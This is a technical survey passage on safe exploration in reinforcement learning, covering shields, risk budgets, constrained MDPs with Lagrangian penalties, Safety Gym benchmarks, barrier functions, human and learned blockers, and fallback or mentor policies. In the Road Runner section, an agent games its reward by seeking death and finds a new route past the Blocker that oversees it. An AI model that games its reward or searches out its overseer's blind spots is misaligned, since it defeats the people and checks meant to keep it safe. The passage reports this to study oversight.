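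They also simulated a warehouse where a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. They applied the shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift succeeded in 16% of episodes with no shielded crossings, 31% with two, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. A designer with limited computing time can therefore get much of the benefit by shielding the busiest places.

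### Limiting the total risk

Jansen and colleagues' shield checks each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the agent may take another risky action at the next step, and the shield does not count the risks already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield can both always keep the total risk below a limit and never interfere with a safe policy.

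The proof uses a very small MDP. A fair coin flip sends a robot to room 1 or room 2. Each room has one harmless action and one fatal action, and the limit on the chance of destruction is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in room 1 meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in room 2. A shield that blocks neither policy has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always takes the fatal action and is certain to destroy the robot. This happens because the shield has information only about the room the robot entered, not about what the policy would have done in the other one.

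Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the agent decide in advance how to distribute risk. They add a budget q to each state, the highest allowed probability of entering a hazard from there. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed q. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, so a hazardous state always has a budget of 1.

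Before the coin toss, the robot has a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to one room and zero to the other, which allows either of the two acceptable policies but not the fatal combination. The budget also limits repeated risks. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 10%, can wait without any risk, and faces a 1% risk on each crossing. If it survives the first crossing, its remaining budget is 9.1%. After ten successful crossings, it has about 0.5% left, so the shield blocks an eleventh.

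Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules keeps its risk within the initial budget, so the guarantee holds from the first training episode, when the agent has learned nothing. But it applies to each episode separately, so risk can accumulate over training.

### Learning the model while using the shield

Shields need a model of the danger, which is part of what exploration was supposed to provide. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state, because without a model nobody can know which actions to block.

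The objection is more serious when the designers have to know more. For the water tank's shield, they need to know only the limits on the flow, and the controller can still learn how to save energy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need to know the transition probabilities that affect safety, but they don't need to know the rewards. Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts behave by watching them, which is practical only if someone can observe the danger safely beforehand.

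The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) needs only the graph of possible transitions in advance. The agent learns the transition probabilities by counting what happens after each action. These counts give an interval for each probability, which narrows as the agent gathers data, and the program periodically recomputes the shield.

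Designers must decide how the shield treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 20% and the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it also stops the agent from learning that a blocked action is harmless. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, a robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect but well-explored route, even though an unexplored one might have been safer.

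By default, Brorholt and colleagues' shield was robust and allowed actions whose lowest risk over the next 100 steps was at most 5%. If no action met this limit, it allowed those within one percentage point of the safest. The agent chose a random action 5% of the time, and the shield did not check these. When the researchers restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

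In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as agents with a shield that used the true probabilities. In one environment, the agent could choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. The unshielded agent's final policy had a 40.1% chance of an accident per episode, while the shielded agent's had none.

The horizon mattered a great deal. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shielded agent chose the dangerous road too. In another environment, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in:

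| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward of the final policy | Chance of an accident per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

An unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.4 there but had a 99.2% chance of an accident. The adaptive shield prevented most accidents but greatly reduced the reward.

None of these results guarantees safety during training. The random actions bypass the shield, and the default shield mostly had to fall back on whichever actions looked least dangerous until its first update, after 1,000 episodes. Some final policies also exceeded the 5% limit. The aircraft's policy, for example, had an accident in 8.3% of episodes.

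### Learning the risk and a way to recover

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train two policies at once. A task policy collects reward, and a backup policy learns to avoid breaking the safety rule. The shield allows the task policy's action at step t only if the total risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy is below a limit ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the overall limit ε, for example

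ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²).

If ε is 1%, the limit is 0.61% on the first step and 0.0061% on the tenth. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the overall limit then holds for any task policy, even on an endless trajectory, if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield calculates the risks correctly.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain these risks.

| Mode | Source of the risk figures | When the guarantee holds |
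|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from counts | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Risks learned directly by a form of Q-learning | Once the learned values have converged |

All three also assume that the shield can recognise a dangerous action within some finite horizon H.

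The model-based guarantee needs a very large amount of data. The number of visits required for each combination of state and action grows as

(H/ε′)² · S · log(A·S/δ),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk and δ is the chance that the estimate fails. With 100 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon, ε′ = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 900 million visits per combination, ignoring a constant factor. The count includes dangerous actions, which a working shield would block. This is the same conflict that a SARSA learner faces beside a permanent hazard. The guarantee can apply to later training or to the finished policy, but not to the exploration that produces the estimates.

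Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man. The learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all of them, and most of the shortfalls were in environments with many states. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they do not include accidents earlier in training.

When the probabilities were known, RECREG earned more reward than Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget method in all four environments used to compare them. In the small Pac-Man game, RECREG earned 0.995 and the budget method earned 0.966, and both kept the chance of staying safe above the required 99%. The budget method allows more policies in theory, but the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its lower rewards to these extra choices.

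The researchers also applied RECREG to Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers, using a neural network that predicts what will appear on later screens. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate. Here the shield estimates risk by simulating the future with the network, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are.

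## Simulated robots with a limit on expected accidents

Unlike a shield, a constrained MDP does not require a model of the danger. The environment only has to report a cost whenever something unsafe happens, and the designers set a limit on the expected total. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. If each collision costs 1 and d is 2, the robot may have two collisions per episode on average. If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve the problem, as it did for the Mars rover. A robot that learns a neural-network policy in an unknown environment needs another method.

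### A price on accidents

The usual method charges the robot a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price until the limit holds. It starts from the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected reward. The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ is therefore the best policy within the limit. Mathematicians call L the Lagrangian and λ the Lagrange multiplier.

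In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy at the current price, using the reward minus λ times the cost. It then measures the new policy's average cost and updates the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + η·(J_c − d)},

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 but causes four bumps, or a slow route, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit is an average of one bump per trip, η is 0.1, and the robot updates the penalty per bump after every trip. It takes the slow route if the two routes are equally good.

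| Trip | Price per bump | Fast route after charges | Slow route | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | 4 |

From trip 5 onwards, the robot takes the fast route once in every four trips, averaging exactly one bump per trip and a reward of 7, the highest that the limit allows. But it has 16 bumps in the first four trips, when the limit allows four. The penalty for bumps starts too low and can rise only after the robot has bumped into things, so the method permits violations while the penalty adjusts.

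A larger step size shortens this early period. With η = 1, the price jumps to 3 after the first trip and the robot switches routes at once. A real policy changes more gradually, so a fast-rising price can overshoot while the robot is still learning the safer behaviour. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe unsafe behaviour while the price is too low and excessive caution once it is too high in *CSPO*. In their tests of a common Lagrangian method, a high initial price often made the policy too cautious, while a low one could lead to long violations or a cost that swung up and down.

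### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots. Point can turn and drive on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals.

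The robots have to avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Half of the 18 environments with hazards are much more crowded than the rest.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 steps with any unsafe contact per episode of 1,000 steps. They compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, two standard methods, ignored unsafe contact. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added an adjustable penalty for it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculated the penalty from scratch at each update to try to keep every new policy within the limit.

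The results below are averages over all 18 environments, expressed as a share of PPO's result. "Excess cost" counts only the final policy's cost above the limit, while "cost during training" counts every unsafe step.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 27% |
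| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 25% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but lost most of the reward. CPO kept much more of the reward but usually failed to meet the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. They tuned each method by hand, so better settings might have changed the figures, and they ran each method only three times per environment.

Doggo had the most trouble. It learned to walk and earn high rewards with PPO and TRPO, but it earned 0% of PPO's reward with PPO-Lagrangian and 5% with TRPO-Lagrangian. A robot that hardly moves can easily keep to a safety limit, as with the quadrotors that stayed almost where they were.

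### Counting accidents during training

Tests of the final policy do not count accidents during learning, so Ray and colleagues also measured the cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to a count of violations of the limit because accidents below the limit also do harm. The cost rate also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, though averaging over a very long run can obscure a high cost at the start. It does not distinguish a steady cost from one that swings between zero and very high values, although they consider the swings clearly worse.

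The limit allows 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a cost rate of 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the limit on average could include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million unsafe ones. These numbers are acceptable in a simulator but far too high for a machine that can break.

### Safety-Gymnasium in 2026

Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, extends Safety Gym with tasks such as running under a speed limit. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine of its tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. Their own method, CSPO, applies a correction as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, without waiting for the penalty to rise. The correction is stronger where changes to the policy have little effect on cost and weaker where a small change could overshoot.

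The table shows the final reward, followed by the final cost, for three of the methods on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| PointButton | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |

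CSPO met the limit on all four tasks. The old Lagrangian method was competitive but slightly exceeded the limit on both Car tasks. However, on a running task called HalfCheetah, a method called FOCOPS met the limit with a higher reward than CSPO (2,871 compared with 2,008).

CSPO's main advantage was how quickly it recovered from violations. After exceeding the limit on PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian needed an average of 7.1 rounds of training, or about 142,000 steps, to get back below it, while CSPO needed 3.1 rounds. Over runs of 500 rounds, CSPO still averaged 66 violations, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian. Its final cost of 23.7 was within the limit, but the robot was still regularly doing something unsafe.

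Results for simulated legged robots have improved since 2019. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes violated the constraint on both CarGoal and DoggoGoal, with rewards close to those of the best competing methods. These percentages are not directly comparable with average costs.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a much faster benchmark, partly modelled on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven safe learning methods for 500 million steps each, but none was best on all tasks. Learning a safe policy from camera images alone, without direct measurements of the robot's position and surroundings, remained largely unsolved.

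### The average number of accidents and the chance of one

Suppose one robot has a single accident in 10% of its episodes, and another has ten accidents in 1% of its episodes. Both average 0.1 accidents per episode, so they satisfy the same limit on expected accidents. But over ten independent episodes, the first robot has a 65% chance of at least one accident and the second has a 10% chance. If accidents only cause scratches, the average repair bill is the same for both, but if a single accident would destroy a robot, the first is ten times as likely to be destroyed in each episode.

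With a 1% chance of an accident per episode, the chance of at least one accident over 1,000 independent episodes is 99.996%. To keep the risk over all of training below 1%, the designers would need to keep the risk per episode to about one in 100,000.

If every accident costs 1, the chance of at least one accident in an episode cannot be higher than the expected number of accidents, so limiting expected cost to 0.1 keeps this chance at or below 10%. Safety Gym's limit of 25 gives no useful bound. A policy could meet it with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 1,000 unsafe steps in 2.5% of episodes and none in the rest.

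Ray and colleagues mention other constraints that account for how accidents are distributed. One limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a chosen amount. Another, called conditional value at risk, limits the average cost of the worst episodes. These can rank policies in opposite ways, so designers have to decide whether a second accident in an episode matters as much as the first. The robot with one accident in 10% of episodes is more likely to have an accident in any given episode than the robot with ten accidents in 1% of episodes, but its worst 1% of episodes have a lower average cost.

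### Turning the chance of an accident into a value function

If even one accident is unacceptable, the designers can limit the probability of ever having one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) calls the hazardous states error states and defines risk as the probability of entering one under a given policy. The paper shows that this probability can be written as an expected total cost.

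To see how, charge a cost of 1 on the step that enters an error state, charge nothing on any other step, and end the episode on entry. The total cost is then 1 if there is an accident and 0 if there is none, so its average is the probability of an accident. Let ρ(s) be this probability from state s. Under a policy π,

ρ(s) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) · [c(s′) + ρ(s′)],

where the sum covers all actions a and next states s′. Here c(s′) is 1 for an error state and 0 otherwise, and ρ is 0 in an error state because the episode has ended. The equation has the same form as one for expected reward, so an agent can learn ρ from experience much as SARSA learns rewards. For the random walker with a goal at the other end, it gives the same 20% risk from square 4.

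This works only if later accidents count in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident on step 500 counts as 0.007 of an accident, so a policy certain to crash on that step would appear to have a risk below 1%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel therefore discounted the reward but not the risk. His algorithm combines the two with an adjustable weight, similar to a penalty for accidents, but adjusts it by a rule of thumb. Tomilin and colleagues define their limit in terms of discounted cost but test the finished policies on undiscounted totals, so the two measures can give different results.

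*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) used the same technique in its experiments with Lagrangian methods. An episode incurred a single cost of 1 if it ended with the agent outside its goal, so the expected cost was the probability of missing the goal.

The change of cost makes the constraint suitable for permanent damage, but an agent without a model still has to learn ρ from accidents.

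### Bounding the risk with a barrier function

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state within T steps. It uses a barrier function B, which gives each state a non-negative number. This number is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and it rises by at most c per step on average.

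Suppose we stop the count when the robot first enters an unsafe state, or after T steps if it never does. The average of B is then at most η + cT. If the robot enters an unsafe state with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least p·ν to the average. It follows that

p ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.02, c = 0.0001 and ν = 1, the bound is 12% for 1,000 steps and 102% for 10,000 steps. Unless c is zero, the bound exceeds 100% and becomes useless when the horizon is long enough.

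The algorithm learns the barrier while it trains the policy. It labels the states in its data as safe or unsafe and fits a smooth function to the labels. It then estimates how much B rises on average after each action, with a margin for error that shrinks as it collects more data. When the robot is in an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the chosen action with the closest one that should lead back to safety. Because this correction happens only after the robot enters an unsafe state, it cannot prevent the first violation.

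They tested the algorithm on seven simulated systems. For example, the four-legged Ant had to keep its body more than 0.25 metres off the ground, though it can run faster with its legs bent.

| System | Training steps | Violations during training | Guaranteed chance of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 64.3% |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 57.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 97.2% |
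| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 95.8% |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 91.5% |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 72.9% |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 87.2% |

The new method's trained policies did well on the larger systems. In tests on the Ant, the method earned an average reward of 5,820 at zero cost, while four methods with an adjustable penalty earned at most 1,404, with average costs from 50 to 412. On the ordinary pendulum, however, the new method had the lowest reward of the five and an average cost of 7.8, compared with 4.2 for the best competitor.

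The pendulum also shows how an average cost differs from a probability. If the guarantee is correct, at most 35.7% of episodes contain an unsafe state. Assuming that each unsafe step has a cost of 1, those episodes must average at least 22 unsafe steps to produce an overall average cost of 7.8.

Majumdar and colleagues' theorem requires every state to have at least one action that keeps the average rise in B within c. This condition doesn't ensure that the learned policy chooses such actions, and the bound applies to that policy only if it does.

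They also state that a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state cannot be written as a limit on total cost. This is true if the cost depends only on the robot's current state and the robot can leave an unsafe state and re-enter it, because repeated visits would then count more than once. Geibel and Wysotzki's construction avoids the problem by ending the episode when the robot enters an unsafe state. If the episode has to continue, the designers can add a bit to the state that records whether the robot has already been unsafe, and assign a cost only when that bit changes. The Lagrangian method can then handle this limit too.

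### Repairable and irreversible harm

Expected-cost limits are popular mainly because they are easy to use. Costs add up in the same way as rewards, so an algorithm needs only a second set of estimates, for the costs, and a weight that sets how much costs count against rewards. The method works with large neural networks and needs no map of the hazards.

Such limits are also easier to choose than penalties. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. In the delivery example, the robot always takes the fast route if the penalty per bump is below 1 and always takes the slow route if it is above 1. An engineer who can tolerate one bump per trip can set the limit to one, and can change the limit and retrain the robot if the requirement changes.

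Keeping costs separate from rewards may also let designers reuse a safety rule across tasks. A rule against striking people, for example, applies whether the robot is assembling furniture or delivering parcels. But a mistake in the cost function can still make the robot unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

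Ray and colleagues also prefer cost limits to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent have a way back, which can rule out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a rover might have to drop a part it no longer needs. With a separate cost, the designers can allow that and penalise only harmful changes. This helps if they can list the harms in advance.

When harm can be repaired, it often makes sense to limit the average amount. A warehouse that budgets for 100 scratched boxes a month may not care whether they come from one bad day or twenty ordinary ones. Accidents early in training are then a known expense, and the robot can keep learning after each one.

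A limit on average accidents is poorly suited to irreversible harm, because the average can stay within the limit even when a fatal accident occurs, and raising the penalty after that accident is too late. Setting the limit to zero does not solve this, because the penalty still rises only after the first accident. The penalty then never falls, since the measured number of accidents cannot be below zero.

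One alternative is to learn from recorded data in which hardly anything went wrong. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a cost function that deliberately marks nearby states as unsafe too. A second model, trained on the recorded data, predicts how the robot moves and simulates accidents absent from that data to help identify doomed states.

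The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero and data that contained few or no violations. Adding the method to several existing algorithms reduced violations and improved safety performance by more than 400%. Learning required no new accidents, but the simulated accidents are only as reliable as the model of how the robot moves, which has the least data near hazards.

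## Learners that hand over to a trusted policy

Designers may have a policy that avoids a danger, such as a human operator or a slow but reliable old controller, even if they cannot model the danger or risk accidents to learn about it. A learner can then explore as long as this fallback policy could still take over safely. Mentee handed over to its mentor only to explore, so it was unprotected when it followed its own plans. Other methods also use the fallback to check the learner's planned actions.

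### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person supervise an agent in three Atari games. They slowed the games down so the person could watch every frame and see the agent's next action. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

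Nothing that happens in these games is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as one.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

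Blocking did not stop the agents from learning to play well. The Pong Blocker also had no failures on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

Penalties without blocking reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them. In Pong, an agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen stops receiving the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after mastering the game, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. With learning on, the probability that the agent's network gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

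Road Runner was harder because the agent gained from dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few examples like this. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one death every 10,000 frames on average.

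A learner that keeps trying new things is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, and it will repeat any that earn reward. A low error rate on the person's old data is therefore weak evidence of safety later in training.

### How much human time blocking needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one frame, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

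The time was this short only because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. Once it had learned not to, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that already attempted the catastrophe this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training the Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer.

Dangers that appear late in a task have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break. They suggest calling the person back only when the agent is about to enter unfamiliar territory, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

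Robotics researchers have since tried to automate more of the work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that rely on human intervention generally still require the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. The paper's system trains a second agent to time the interventions, choose the corrections and hand control back, while a person stays ready to take over.

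### Exploring within reach of a cautious policy

A program can take over the person's role entirely if it can predict what would happen after a handover. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) built the algorithm SOOPER on this idea in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Its fallback is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Because the simulator may be inaccurate, training must keep the policy safe under every version of the dynamics that the designers consider plausible.

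The task is a constrained MDP with a budget d for the expected cost of each episode. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond, along with an estimate of how uncertain the model is about each state and action. Before each action a in state s, it checks whether

C + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d.

C is the cost so far in this episode, t is the number of steps taken, and γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the fallback policy. The cost under the worst plausible model would be ideal but is too hard to compute, so the algorithm instead adds a penalty for uncertainty at every predicted step. If the test fails, the fallback policy chooses the action.

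Suppose there is no discounting and a car has used 0.5 of its budget of 2. The model predicts that a sharp turn followed by the fallback policy would add 1.2. On familiar ground the uncertainty penalty is 0.2, so the total is 1.9 and the car may turn. On unfamiliar ground the penalty is 0.5, so the total is 2.2 and the fallback policy takes over. If later data reduce the penalty there to 0.2, the car may make the same turn.

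The agent looks for better policies inside its learned model, where a crash does no harm. Each simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point, so it does better by finding a route that earns more without a handover. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain.

This bonus is necessary because the best safe policy may fail the test at first. The car has to collect data near a shortcut before it can show that the shortcut is safe, even if driving there earns little reward. Many earlier methods gathered such data in a separate phase that ignored the task. SOOPER combines the bonus with the task reward, so it can improve at the task while it widens its choice of safe policies.

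### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They also prove a bound on the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. This bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a term that measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If that term grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

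The proof requires random noise of a known form, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. As with SafeOpt, engineers usually cannot derive that bound. The experiments instead used several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions don't differ and the penalty is too small.

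The budget also limits only the average cost, and the agent starts over after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list as open problems how to limit the probability of entering particular states and how to learn from a single run without resets.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, with fallback policies trained under the wrong dynamics. On each task it matched or outperformed every other method that also met the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it had to balance a pole using only small greyscale images, and when its fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

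The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to get to a goal behind three tyres. The car received commands 60 times a second, and both its controls and its position measurements were delayed. Its fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five training runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and by the end its reward was about twice the fallback's. Because the limit applied to total cost, the car may still have touched a tyre.

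### Learning what is safe from an advisor's choices

Without resets, a single trap can permanently limit the reward an agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with only one attempt can still do well if it can sometimes let an advisor act for it. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some small ε.

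Suppose a machine has a red lever and a green one, and one of them wrecks it. An agent on its own can only guess which. If it delegates once to an advisor that never does anything ruinous, and the advisor pulls the green lever, the agent learns that green is safe without touching either lever itself.

Kosoy's agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, and delegates to the advisor if not.

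The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, a far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate repeatedly. The asymptotically optimal agents of Cohen and colleagues have to keep trying everything because they cannot dismiss unlikely worlds. Dropping hypotheses carries a small risk for Kosoy's agent, which discards the true one with a probability of at most about ηN.

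The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor yields at least about ηε of information on average. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average.

If η is chosen well, the bound on delegations grows only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long raises this bound tenfold and cuts the bound on average reward lost per step to a tenth. The agent can also far outperform its advisor. For example, if every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally.

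These bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. Even if one ignores every factor except N and the horizon, the limit on lost reward is informative only when the horizon is longer than N⁶ steps, which is a million steps for ten hypotheses and a trillion for a hundred. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is one of the hypotheses and that the number of states is finite.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

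A real agent will hardly ever be in exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge which earlier advice still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, describes each situation x by n numbers and assumes that a mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor's action in x′ is used in x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the chance with the mentor's own choice for x by at most

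L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. They call this local generalization.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as the agent's planned running time grows.

Local generalization alone does not let an agent avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Suppose each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and which one it is doesn't depend on the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million steps, its chance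 of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

The agent needs a learnable pattern in the mentor's behaviour. A mentor who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance follows such a pattern, because the answer at one distance limits the possible answers at others. In the 10,000 sections, every combination of answers was possible. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, it also requires that the situations not be concentrated on a few hand-picked points.

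The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor on occasional random steps to update the weights. On other steps, it picks a policy by weight and searches for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends. If it finds none close enough, it queries the mentor.

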